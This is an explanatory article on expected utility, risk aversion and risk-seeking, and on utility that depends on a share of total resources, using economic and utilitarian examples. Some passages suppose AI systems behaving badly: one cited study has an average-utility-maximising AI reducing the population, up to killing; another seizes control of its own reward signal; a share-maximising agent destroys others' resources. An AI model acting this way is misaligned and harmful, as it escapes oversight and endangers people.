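# Risk-seeking and the value of extreme outcomes when utility scales with available resources

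## Utility, resources and attitudes to risk

An agent is risk-seeking about a good if it would rather take a gamble over amounts of that good than receive the gamble's average amount for certain. In textbook models, the agent's utility, a number that measures how strongly it prefers an outcome, depends only on how much of the good it ends up with. Some utility functions also depend on how much is available. For instance, an agent might care about the fraction of a world's resources that goes to its values, or count the same fraction as worth more in a larger world. Such preferences can make an agent take gambles it would otherwise refuse, and can let an improbable scenario with vast resources determine a decision almost by itself.

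Resources are whatever an agent can turn into outcomes it values, such as money, land, matter or energy. Controlled resources (r) are those that an agent gets to use, or that go toward a set of values, in an outcome. Available resources (R) are all those that anyone could use in a world. The ordinary theory of risk deals only with r.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of possible consequences with a probability for each, where the probabilities sum to 1. A coin toss that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails is a lottery, and so is a sea voyage or a choice of career once someone has put probabilities on how it may turn out. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its consequences, with each consequence counting in proportion to its probability:

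EU = p₁u(c₁) + p₂u(c₂) + …

An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the largest sum.

Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a 1738 Latin paper, imagined a very poor man with a ticket that has equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought that the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The average payout is the same for both men, so it cannot explain why one should sell and the other should buy. Bernoulli therefore proposed averaging the utility of the ducats instead.

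In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utility numbers from an agent's preferences between lotteries. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2017) describes the method. Given three outcomes, with A the best, C the worst and B in between, the method sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then finds the lottery between A and C that the agent considers exactly as good as B. If that lottery gives A with a probability of 3/4, then u(B) = 3/4.

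An agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some function u if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms listed in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Decision Making under Risk*. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its rankings are never circular. If it prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse (continuity). If it prefers p to q, it also prefers a coin toss between p and any third lottery to the same coin toss between q and that third lottery (independence).

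The 1 and the 0 in the recipe were arbitrary. Someone who had set u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 20 would have found u(B) = 80 and predicted the same choices. In general, u and au + b represent the same preferences whenever a is positive, and no function of any other form does. Decision theorists therefore call a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

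The order of the outcomes is not enough to determine which choice has the higher expected utility, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose that staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. For a different walker, with utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so this walker should leave it.

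*Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* uses ice cream to show how adding a constant to a utility function can cause confusion. Vanilla has utility 3, chocolate 8 and getting nothing 0, so a half chance of chocolate, worth 4, beats vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to both flavours seems to reverse the preference, since half of 12 is less than 7. But getting nothing is also an outcome, and the zero of a utility scale has no special meaning, so its utility must rise from 0 to 4 as well. The gamble is then worth 8, which is still more than the 7 for vanilla.

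### From outcomes to resources

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is defined over whole outcomes, and resources are a means to them. The utility of resources, u(r), is shorthand for the utility of the best outcome that the agent can reach with r. Friedman, Isaac and colleagues (2014), in *Risky Curves*, call preferences over income "induced" because people want money mainly for what it buys.

The shape of u(r) depends on the agent's opportunities as much as on its tastes. Suppose three projects each require one unit of resources and yield utilities of 10, 6 and 3. An agent that picks the best first gets 10 from one unit, 16 from two and 19 from three. Each unit adds less than the one before, even though the agent has not become sated. Friedman and colleagues think this is the most persuasive explanation of why marginal utility falls. Opportunities can also make later units add more than earlier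 ones. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, so the second 2,000 are worth far more to him than the first. He set such cases aside as very rare, but any goal that has no value until it is complete produces the same shape.

Attitudes to risk concern resources, because an expected-utility maximiser cannot be averse to risk in utility itself. It must be indifferent between a certain outcome of utility 5 and an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 10, since both options have expected utility 5. If it prefers the certain outcome, the assigned utilities are wrong, because by the recipe above that outcome should have a utility greater than 5. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, similarly says that gambling is compatible with his postulates of rational choice but the "love of danger"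 is not.

An attitude to risk always concerns a particular good. The economist David Friedman notes in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't* that a person's aversion to gambles over income is no evidence of how they treat gambles over anything else.

### Concave, linear and convex utility

Utility over resources is concave if each further unit adds less than the last, linear if each adds the same, and convex if each adds more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* matches each shape to an attitude to risk by comparing a lottery with getting its average amount for certain. An agent is risk-averse if, for every lottery, it likes the certain amount at least as well as the lottery, which is true exactly when its utility is concave. A risk-neutral agent is always indifferent between the two and has linear utility. A risk-seeking agent always likes the lottery at least as well as the certain amount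 and has convex utility.

A straight line joining two points on a utility curve shows why the curve's shape determines attitudes to risk. The expected utility of a gamble between the two corresponding amounts lies on the line, and the utility of getting the gamble's average amount for certain lies on the curve, directly above or below. A concave curve runs above the line, so the certain amount is preferred, while a convex curve runs below it, so the gamble is preferred.

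Take a choice between 50 units for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100.

| Utility function | Utility of a sure 50 | Expected utility of the gamble | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √r (concave) | 7.07 | 5 | 25 | the sure 50 |
| r (linear) | 50 | 50 | 50 | indifferent |
| r² (convex) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 70.7 | the gamble |

Economists call the fourth column the certainty equivalent. Certainty equivalents can be compared across rows because they are amounts of resources, whereas utilities can't because each function has its own arbitrary scale. The agent with √r would swap the gamble for any guaranteed amount above 25 units, while the agent with r² would refuse 70.

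### Measuring curvature

The second derivative u″ tells how fast the slope of the curve changes, which makes it the natural candidate for a measure of risk aversion. It fails because the scale of u is arbitrary: multiply every utility by ten and u″ grows tenfold while the agent's choices stay as they were. Dividing by the slope u′ cures this. The result is the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

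A(r) = −u″(r) / u′(r)

The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″(r)/u′(r), is positive for concave utility, zero for linear utility and negative for convex utility. It is 1/(2r) for an agent with utility √r and −1/r for an agent with utility r², so at 50 units of resources the coefficients are 0.01 and −0.02.

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, tied A(r) to the risk premium, the amount by which a gamble's average exceeds its certainty equivalent. For a small gamble, the premium is roughly half the variance times A(r). Suppose an agent with 50 units faces an even chance of gaining or losing one unit (variance 1). With utility √r, it would give up about 0.005 units to avoid the gamble, and with utility r², it would give up about 0.01 units to keep it.

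The relative measure multiplies by the amount the agent already has:

ρ(r) = −r · u″(r) / u′(r)

Relative risk aversion measures aversion to gambles over a proportion of one's resources, while absolute risk aversion concerns gambles over a fixed amount. The relative measure has no units, so its value is the same whether resources, r, are measured in grams or tonnes. At every level of resources, it equals 1/2 when utility is √r, 0 when utility is r, and −1 when utility is r².

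Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility logarithmic. Absolute risk aversion is then 1/r, which falls with wealth, while relative risk aversion is always 1. In one of his examples, two players each stake 50 ducats on a fair even bet. The bet is as bad as a certain loss of a little over 13 ducats for the player who owns 100, and about 6 for a player who owns 200. Bernoulli applied the same reasoning to a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles, when five ships in a hundred sink and insurance costs 800 rubles. The merchant should buy the insurance only if his other wealth is below roughly 5,043 rubles.

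Both measures are local, meaning they describe small gambles around one level of resources, and a curve like the prisoner's can be concave in one stretch and convex in another. For larger risks, Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, introduced a separate notion called size-of-risk aversion, in which agents pay a larger percentage above the fair price to insure against a larger risk.

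### What curvature means

Economists and philosophers agree on this mathematics but disagree about what it describes. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) trace two readings. In Bernoulli's, the curve shows how much each additional unit benefits the agent, and risk aversion follows from this. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended the other reading around 1950, in which the curve shows only which gambles the agent accepts.

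David Friedman gives the case for the first reading. Someone with an income of $60,000 who gambles on ending up with either $20,000 or $100,000 risks losing $40,000 worth of the things they now buy to gain another $40,000 worth. People buy the more important things first, so the loss outweighs the gain, and a sensible person declines even without any additional distaste for risk.

However, two people can make the same choice for different reasons. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves. He refuses to trade it for an even chance of no copies or three. An analyst calls him risk-averse, but he objects that he has trained himself out of any such feeling and has no use for more copies. Another owner might value every copy equally and refuse the trade because she hates gambling. The same concave utility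 curve fits both owners, so we can't infer from the curve alone how much an owner values the extra copies.

A defender of the second reading can accept all this and reply that a utility function only has to represent choices. Stefánsson and Bradley think this reply is too easy. People use expected utility to explain and recommend choices, and a recommendation has to be based on utilities that exist before the choice is made.

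Alaoui and Penta offer a way to separate two sources of curvature in a utility function, the falling value of extra money and an attitude to risk as such. They compare money with a second good, where f(m) is the amount of that good worth as much to the agent as m units of money. If this reference good does not interact with the agent's attitude to monetary gambles, then u(m) = g(f(m)), where g is either linear or an exponential function with one parameter, α. The absolute risk aversion of u is then α · f′(m) plus the absolute risk aversion of f. The first term comes from the attitude to risk, and the second from the falling value of money. Within expected utility theory, a person who values every dollar equally can therefore still be risk-averse. The result depends on the reference good, which is an idealisation, and they look for real goods that come close to it.

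On either reading, the curvature of utility probably doesn't explain why people turn down small favourable bets. Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who is noticeably cautious over modest stakes must be absurdly cautious over large ones.

The dispute does not affect what an agent with a given u will choose, but it matters when someone argues from how good outcomes are to which gambles are worth taking. Suppose a person believes that a second flourishing galaxy would be exactly as good as the first. On Bernoulli's reading, that person must be risk-neutral about galaxies, while on the other reading they could also be risk-averse or risk-seeking.

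Every utility function so far has depended only on r, the resources an agent controls. Now consider a world that holds 1 unit of resources with probability 0.99 and 1,000,000 units with probability 0.01. An agent that controls one unit has everything in the first case and a millionth of everything in the second, yet u(r) assigns both the same utility. An agent that cares about its share of the total would value them very differently. So might an agent that thinks more is at stake in the larger world. We would represent this by multiplying its utilities there by a larger factor. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change any choices, but using different factors in different worlds can change many. How does an agent's attitude to risk change when its utility also depends on the total resources available?

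## Three ways utility can depend on available resources

An agent's utility may depend only on the resources it controls, on its share of all available resources, or on that share and the size of the world together. One formula can represent versions of all three:

u = R^γ · f(r/R)

The function f assigns a value to each share r/R, and the size exponent γ sets how much more the same share is worth in a larger world. In a world ten times larger, the same share is worth 10^γ times as much. The formula is a way to compare views, not a named theory in ethics or economics.

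If γ is 0, the factor R^γ is always 1, so utility is share-based and depends only on r/R. If γ is above 0, utility is size-scaled. With γ = 1 and f(r/R) = r/R, the R's cancel, leaving u = r, so the agent cares only about how many resources it controls. The table uses this linear f with three values of γ for the world that may hold 1 unit or 1,000,000.

| Outcome | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
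| 1 unit in the small world (all of it) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 unit in the large world (a millionth) | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 500,000 units in the large world (half) | 0.5 | 500 | 500,000 |

An agent with γ = 0 would rather have all of the small world than half of the large one, but the other two agents would much prefer half of the large one.

Some curved functions of r also fit the formula. For example, √r equals √R · √(r/R), so its size exponent is 1/2 and its f is a square root. Among functions of r alone, only powers of r and their constant multiples fit. This is because r = R when the agent controls everything, and the formula then gives u = R^γ · f(1), a constant times a power of R. A function of r that levels off at some ceiling therefore does not fit.

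*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) classifies moral views by how the greatest value a civilisation could achieve grows with the resources it controls. In the case r = R, this growth is linear if γ = 1, faster than linear if γ is above 1, and slower if γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0, the greatest achievable value is the same in every world. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider faster-than-linear growth very implausible.

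Adding a constant to u never changes a choice, but adding one to f can, because R^γ multiplies it. With γ = 1, replacing r/R with r/R + 1 turns u = r into u = r + R, and the agent then prefers a larger world even if it controls none of it. Unless f is a logarithm, f(0) = 0 from here on, so having nothing is equally bad in worlds of every size.

### Total and average utilitarianism

Utilitarians face a similar question about whether a larger population is better than a smaller one if everyone is equally well off in both. Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, so they consider twice as many equally happy people twice as good. Average utilitarians divide that sum by the number of people, so they consider the two populations equally good.

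Economists use a family of welfare functions that ranges from average to total utilitarianism. *Verification Results for Age-Structured Models of Economic-Epidemics Dynamics* (2020) uses a version that multiplies utility per person by n^ν, where n is the number of people, and sets the utility of the dead and the unborn at zero. Setting ν = 1 gives total utilitarianism. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and existential risk from advanced AI, lets ν take any value from 0 to 1 and adds a second parameter for aversion to inequality. With ν = 1/2, a population four times as large counts for twice as much if its members are equally well off. Some philosophers hold similar variable-value views, on which extra people make a population better but each adds less than the one before.

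Because ν is an exponent on people and γ is an exponent on resources, equating them requires some assumptions, both to put total utilitarianism at γ = 1 and to put average utilitarianism at γ = 0.

The main assumption for total utilitarianism is that each unit of resources produces the same welfare however many units are already in use, which makes utility proportional to r. If later units produced less, total welfare would be a concave function of r, even though every life still counted equally. A total utilitarian also cares about the people whom other agents' resources support. If the choice does not affect those people, their welfare adds the same amount to every option, so it does not affect the comparison.

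Average utilitarianism matches share-based utility only under certain assumptions about how the number of people depends on available resources. Suppose every unit in the world supports one person, who has welfare 1 if the agent controls that unit and 0 otherwise. Average welfare then equals r/R, the agent's share of resources. But if unused resources support nobody, one person with welfare 1 in an otherwise empty universe brings the average to 1, even though r/R is close to zero. An average utilitarian would therefore see no loss in leaving the rest of the universe empty, while an agent that cares about its share of resources would lose almost all the utility it could get.

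Average utilitarians can also behave much like total utilitarians when most of the population is beyond their influence. Suppose the existing people have an average welfare of 5, and an average utilitarian can add either 20 people with welfare 6 or 3 people with welfare 9. If only one person exists already, adding the 3 is better, since it brings the average to 8 rather than 5.95, but adding the 20 is better if at least 23 people exist already. Each option raises the average by its total surplus over 5, which is 20 for the larger group and 12 for the smaller, divided by the new population. When the existing population is large enough, the new population is almost the same size under either option, so the option with the larger surplus raises the average more.

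*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves this in general. As the background population grows, average utilitarianism converges to a critical-level view, which adds up how far each life's welfare is above or below a fixed level, in this case the background population's average welfare.

### When the size of the world is known and fixed

If the denominator is exactly constant, the size exponent has no effect on choices at all. Suppose the agent knows R and cannot change it. The expected utility of a gamble over controlled resources is then

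EU = p₁R^γ f(r₁/R) + p₂R^γ f(r₂/R) + … = R^γ · [p₁f(r₁/R) + p₂f(r₂/R) + …]

The factor R^γ is the same positive number for every option, so it cannot affect which option has the highest expected utility. The ranking depends only on the part in brackets, which does not contain γ.

For example, let R = 100 and f(s) = s², and offer the agent a choice between 50 units for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. If γ = 0, the sure amount has utility 0.25 and the gamble has expected utility 0.5. If γ = 1, these values are 25 and 50, and if γ = 3, they are 250,000 and 500,000. The gamble has twice the expected utility of the sure amount in each case. An agent that thinks far more is at stake in larger worlds therefore takes the same risks as one that cares only about its share, as long as both know the size of their world.

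Differentiating u gives the same result for relative risk aversion, which becomes

ρ = −s · f″(s)/f′(s), where s = r/R

so the agent is risk-averse if f is concave and risk-seeking if f is convex, whatever the size exponent.

The size of the world can still matter because it determines what share a given amount of resources represents. Suppose an agent only wants a majority, so that f is 0 for shares up to one half and 1 above that. In a world of 100 units, 60 units give it everything it wants, but in a world of 1,000 they give it nothing it wants. So for every γ, it would gamble with 60 units in the larger world but not in the smaller one.

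The proof takes R^γ outside the brackets, which requires R to be the same in every term. This step fails if the agent is uncertain about R or if its choice affects R.

### When the choice changes the size of the world

An agent with u = r/R that holds 10 units in a world of 100 has a utility of 0.1. Suppose a deal would give it 10 more units and give others 200 more. It would then hold 20 of 310 units, and its utility would fall to about 0.065. The agent refuses, even though the deal would double its resources and make everyone else richer. If it could instead destroy 50 of the 90 units that others hold, it would have 10 of the remaining 50, and its utility would double to 0.2.

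This agent would even give up some of its own resources to destroy everyone else's. Its utility depends only on the ratio between the two, which starts at 1 to 9, so it would give up one unit of its own to destroy more than nine of theirs.

Raising the size exponent reduces the problem, but with a linear f it disappears only when γ reaches 1:

| Option | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
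| Do nothing (10 of 100) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Accept the deal (20 of 310) | 0.065 | 1.14 | 20 |
| Destroy 50 of others' units (10 of 50) | 0.20 | 1.41 | 10 |

The agent with γ = 1/2 accepts the deal if the only alternative is to do nothing, but it would rather destroy the 50 units than do either. When f is linear, u = r · R^(γ−1), so for a fixed r, utility rises as R shrinks if γ is below 1. An agent with γ = 1 is indifferent to what others hold, and an agent with γ above 1 prefers that they have more.

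Average utilitarianism has a version of this problem, since removing people can raise average utility. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a powerful AI system that maximises average utility over time and concludes that the system would prefer a small population. It might reduce the population by anything from birth control to killing.

Whether killing someone would raise average welfare depends on who is counted. A commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a blog post about gambles that trade a chance of survival for a longer life, points out that average utilitarians usually count everyone who ever exists, not just those alive at a given time. Suppose nine people have a lifetime welfare of 10 and a tenth person has 5, for an average of 9.5. If the tenth person dies early with a lifetime welfare of 3, the average among the living rises to 10. But the average over everyone who ever lived falls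 to 9.3, because the tenth person still counts.

### Dividing by what could have been reached

Share-based utility can be repaired in a similar way, by dividing by all the resources that could have been used, whether or not they still exist. Destroying 50 units then leaves the denominator at 100, so the agent gains nothing. The repair also reverses the agent's decision about the deal. The 210 new units count as resources that could have been used even if the agent refuses, so the denominator is 310 either way. Refusing gives the agent 10/310, or about 0.03, and accepting gives it 20/310, or about 0.06.

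The repair works in these examples because the denominator no longer depends on the agent's choice, so the result about worlds of fixed size applies again. But it requires deciding which resources could have been reached, and from what date. Suppose the agent recalculates the denominator each day as whatever is still within reach. If it destroys 50 units today, tomorrow's denominator will be 50 and its share will be 0.2. An agent that cares about tomorrow's share therefore has an incentive to destroy resources again, so the date must be fixed permanently.

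The boundary of the reachable world is also hard to draw. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the part of the universe that our actions could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies. A civilisation that fills the Milky Way has a share of 1 if only our galaxy counts as available, but about one 20-billionth if all of them do. Which resources count depends on what future technology could achieve and how hard anyone could have tried. If the universe is deterministic, then on a strict reading only what actually happens could ever have happened, so the resources in use at the end are all that could have been used, and the share is always 1. To avoid this, the agent has to treat some facts as open to choice and others as given.

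If each agent counts only what it could have reached itself, agents with the same values may disagree because they have different powers. Suppose two altruists both want as many units as possible to go to good purposes, and they must choose between saving 10 units in country A and 50 in country B. Both could have reached 100 units in A, but in B the first altruist could have reached 100 and the second 1,000. If each adds up the shares saved in the two countries, the first compares 0.1 with 0.5 and helps B, while the second compares 0.1 with 0.05 and helps A. A denominator that covers everything anyone could have reached would remove this disagreement, but it would require an estimate of what everyone could do.

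Moorhouse and MacAskill also measure outcomes against what is achievable. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. They use one such future for the whole range of possibilities, so this only sets the scale of utility. Share-based utility changes the preferences themselves, because it gives full control a value of 1 in every world, however small.

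Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a problem for such scales when someone is uncertain between moral theories and has to compare value across them. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose someone had assumed that the best feasible future was equally valuable on every theory. After learning of the discovery, she would have had to give a theory on which value has no upper limit less than a billionth of its previous weight, even in choices whose effects had not changed. They consider this absurd.

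A share-based agent with a linear f faces a similar revision. If the denominator becomes a billion times larger, every gain the agent could make becomes a billionth as valuable. Its choices among those gains stay the same, because they all shrink by the same factor. But if the agent also cares about something it does not measure as a share, such as keeping a promise, that now counts for a billion times more relative to those gains.

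### Utility rescaled to current holdings

Utility may also depend on the agent's own situation. In *The Utility of Wealth*, Markowitz (1952) wanted to explain why people seek some risks and avoid others. According to a University of Oxford abstract for a talk on this work, his utility function is bounded above and below and depends on the deviation from customary wealth, the amount a person is used to having. Coelho and McClure (1998), in *Social context and the utility of wealth*, later added variables for a person's social context to his model.

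The evidence that such curves describe real people is mixed. Blackburn and Ukhov (2006) inferred investors' utility functions from the prices of Dow Jones stocks and options on them, and found support for curves with reference points and convex stretches, including Markowitz's. But Daniel Friedman and Shyam Sunder (2011), in a working paper also called *Risky Curves*, reviewed sixty years of attempts to estimate utility curves and concluded that nobody had found one that usefully predicts choices outside the data used to fit it.

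Markowitz subtracted customary wealth from an agent's wealth, but an agent can also divide by its current holdings. Suppose an agent with holdings w assigns utility v(x/w) to ending up with x units. Its utility function then changes whenever its holdings change. Whether its preferences over final amounts also change depends on v.

If v is a power function or a logarithm, an agent that rescales its utility every day makes the same choices as one that never does. For a power function v(z) = z^a, we get v(x/w) = x^a / w^a, so w only multiplies every utility by the same number. For a logarithm, ln(x/w) = ln x − ln w, so w only adds a constant.

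With other functions, the agent's preferences generally change with its current resources. For example, an agent with v(z) = 2^z might have to choose between ending up with 3 units for certain and an even chance of ending up with 0 or 5. If it now holds 1 unit, the sure amount has utility 8 and the gamble has expected utility 16.5, so it gambles. If it now holds 5 units, the final outcomes and probabilities are the same, but the utilities are about 1.52 and 1.5, so it takes the sure amount.

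Relative risk aversion shows which smooth functions avoid this. With utility v(x/w), an agent's relative risk aversion at x is that of v at the point x/w. If its preferences are to be the same for every w, the relative risk aversion of v must be the same at every point, so it must be a constant, ρ. Then u″/u′ = −ρ/r, and integrating twice gives

u(r) = r^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or u(r) = ln r if ρ = 1

up to scale and an added constant. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion. The family includes r² as well as √r, so a risk-seeking agent can rescale its utility consistently too.

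Similarly, when utility depends on final wealth minus customary wealth, changes in customary wealth leave a person's ranking of gambles over final wealth the same only if absolute risk aversion is constant. Only linear and exponential functions meet this condition, and all of these are unbounded in at least one direction. Markowitz's function is bounded at both ends, so a person with that utility function will rank some gambles over final wealth differently as they get used to being richer or poorer.

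A more extreme case is an agent that always wants to double what it has. It assigns utility 1 to having at least twice its current holdings and 0 to anything less. It starts with 1 unit, and someone offers it an even chance of 2 units or nothing. Keeping its unit has utility 0 and the gamble has expected utility 1/2, so it accepts. If it wins, it holds 2 units, but now it wants 4, so it accepts the next even gamble too. After ten gambles, it has 1,024 units with probability 1/1024 and nothing otherwise.

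This plan is much worse by the agent's initial standards than gambling once and stopping, which would have given it a 1/2 chance of doubling its original unit. Gambling ten times gives it only a 1/1024 chance. The agent would at first gladly let someone lock up its winnings after the first gamble, but it would want them back as soon as it won.

An agent with a fixed utility of r² would also accept all ten gambles, with the same chance of losing everything. But it would not regret the plan at any stage, because each gamble doubles its expected utility, from 1 at the start to 1,024 for the whole series. A commenter on the online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* predicts that an AI system with convex utility would keep playing such lotteries until the probability that it had lost everything exceeded 99.9999%. Twenty double-or-nothing gambles would be enough to reach that probability.

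## Risk-seeking when the total is known

When the size of the world is known and fixed, an agent seeks risk wherever its utility curve is convex, regardless of its size exponent. An agent that carries out its best projects first would ordinarily get less from each further unit of resources, so convexity requires something that makes later units more useful than earlier ones.

### Where convexity comes from

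Some goods are worth nothing to an agent who can pay for only part of them. A tenant who pays 90% of the rent, for example, can still lose the home (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026, *The desperation threshold*). Tshuva, in *A Model of Indivisible Consumption Categories*, applies this idea to most kinds of spending. A car owner has to pay for the car, fuel and compulsory insurance before driving anywhere. Beyond that minimum, each extra unit spent on driving adds less utility than the last. The consumer's utility curve is therefore concave while the categories of spending stay the same, but steepens where extra money makes a new category affordable.

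Suppose a project requires 10 units and yields a utility of 30, while a unit spent on anything else yields 1. An agent with 5 units has a utility of 5. Swapping them for an even chance of 10 units or nothing would give it an expected utility of 15, so the agent gambles. It would even accept a one-in-four chance of 10 units, which averages 2.5 units but has an expected utility of 7.5. Once it has 10 units, it becomes cautious, because swapping them for an even chance of 5 or 15 units would lower its expected utility from 30 to 20.

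Increasing returns can make a utility curve steeper as resources grow, even without a threshold. If a factory's output is the square of its inputs, r, an owner who values every unit of output equally has utility r². This effect can be canceled if the owner values each extra unit of output less than the last. For example, an owner whose utility is the square root of output has utility r and is risk-neutral about inputs.

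In a competition, the last few units can also be the most valuable, because a slight lead may win the whole prize. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* mentions evolutionary methods of training AI systems, in which a very small advantage over the previous best can be a complete victory.

The same essay describes a more extreme source of convexity. Suppose an AI system has taken control of its own reward signal and wants the number stored there to be as large as possible. The largest number that fits in n bits of memory is 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the reward the system can give itself. Its utility is then exponential in memory, provided it values the number itself. If it valued the number of digits instead, its utility would be roughly linear.

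Ordinary training might also produce convex utility. Improvements get harder to find as a system gets better, so designers may give more reward for later ones to keep the system searching. One commenter on the essay doubted that this would make utility convex, because a system rewarded much more for later solutions would learn to delay finding them. The essay leaves open whether advanced AI systems would have concave or convex utility.

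### Why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage (1948), in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*, wanted to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets. If marginal utility falls everywhere, nobody should accept a fair gamble. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology*, quotes their view that the economist Alfred Marshall had responded to this problem by giving up on using utility to explain risky choices. Friedman and Savage instead dropped the assumption that marginal utility always falls, and proposed a utility curve that is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at high wealth. One rationale they offered was that extra money has falling value within a social class, but enough money to enter a higher class is worth a great deal.

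For example, suppose a person owns 10 units, and 0, 9, 10 and 100 units give utilities of 0, 95, 100 and 800. If this person has a 10% chance of losing everything, full insurance at a fair price costs 1 unit. Insuring gives a utility of 95, while going without gives an expected utility of 90. In a year without that danger, the same person would pay 1 unit for a 1 in 130 chance of winning 91. The ticket returns only 70% of its price on average, which is about what Du Buisson de Courson reports for American state lotteries, but it still raises expected utility from 100 to about 100.4.

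Friedman and Savage claimed that people choose as if they consulted a "wiggly utility curve" before gambling, not that they actually do so, and asked critics to judge the theory by its predictions. Pryor, in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective*, used the ideas behind the curve to predict which precapitalist societies gambled, and reported accurate predictions from a regression analysis. However, societies differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the shape of anyone's utility curve. Daniel Friedman and Shyam Sunder reviewed attempts to estimate individual curves, and those attempts were much less successful.

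Indivisible goods can produce a curve of this kind even if people are otherwise risk-averse, as Larry Jones shows in *A Note on the Joint Occurrence of Insurance and Gambling* (2008). In his model, winners "jump across" the indivisibility, for instance by retiring or buying a holiday home, and the very poor and very rich do not gamble. Vasquez (2017), in *Utility of wealth with many indivisibilities*, considers buyers who choose among many indivisible goods, and finds that demand for gambling is the norm and is stronger at low wealth. The two models probably differ about the poor because a single expensive good can be far beyond their means, while a long list of goods usually includes something they can almost afford.

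In 1980, Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott objected to Friedman and Savage that someone who cannot afford a large purchase could also save up for it. According to Tshuva's summary, they argued that saving or borrowing can be better than gambling under several conditions.

Suppose the earlier agent receives 5 units every month and can buy something worth 30 units of utility for 10. If it takes an even gamble each month, its expected utility is 15 a month. If it saves one month and buys the next, it gets 30 every two months, the same average without risk. Interest on the savings would make saving more attractive to a patient agent, and an impatient one might borrow the money to buy sooner.

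But saving matches gambling only when the total pays for a whole number of purchases with nothing left over. Suppose the agent receives 4 units a month for three months. By saving, it can make one purchase and have 2 units left, for a total utility of 32. If it instead takes a 40% chance of 10 units each month, its expected total utility is 36. Hartley and Farrell (2002), in *Can expected utility theory explain gambling?*, show that when the interest rate equals the rate at which agents discount the future, agents want to gamble unless their income is one of a finite set of values. When the two rates differ, agents still want to gamble within a range of incomes.

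In a working-paper version of the article, Hartley and Farrell (2009) add that neither case explains repeated gambling, which requires some imperfection in the market for loans. For example, people may gamble persistently if the interest rate on borrowing is higher than the rate on saving and their discount rate lies between the two.

Saving does not help an agent that wants a larger final share of a fixed total. An agent that controls half of the world's resources won't gain the other half by saving, however long it waits.

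### The desperation threshold

Poverty appears to make people both more and less willing to take risks. In a sample of 17,000 Swedes, those with less money were less likely to invest in risky assets such as shares, even after allowing for how much they invested in total. But in American states with lotteries, the average adult in the poorest 1% of zip codes spends $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%.

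Du Buisson de Courson and three co-authors explain both patterns with their "desperation threshold" model. Its utility curve has a cliff where a person can barely meet their basic needs. Below the cliff is a rock bottom, where losing more makes life no worse. This may be because the person already can't meet any needs, or because the welfare state or bankruptcy law limits how much worse off they can get.

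Suppose a family needs 100 units a month. With 110, it should refuse an even chance of gaining or losing 20, because a loss would leave it short. With 90, it is already short, so it should accept the same gamble. It might even accept an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 40, though it would lose 10 units on average. A football team that is one goal down in the last minutes may send its goalkeeper forward for the same reason, since losing 2–0 is hardly worse than losing 1–0.

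The model predicts that people just above the threshold take fewer risks than the rich, while people below it take more risks than those who can meet their needs. It also predicts that willingness to take risks varies more among the poor, and more from month to month in the same person, because small changes in resources can move a poor person across the threshold.

Laboratory experiments mostly agree with the model. In one by Mishra and Lalumière, 115 Canadian students gathered apples on a computer and needed a minimum number to "survive the week" and earn $2. They chose between trees with the same average yield but different variability. The more likely a steady tree was to leave them short, the more often they chose a variable one. This shows that people can respond sensibly to a threshold set by an experimenter, but it doesn't show that poverty creates one.

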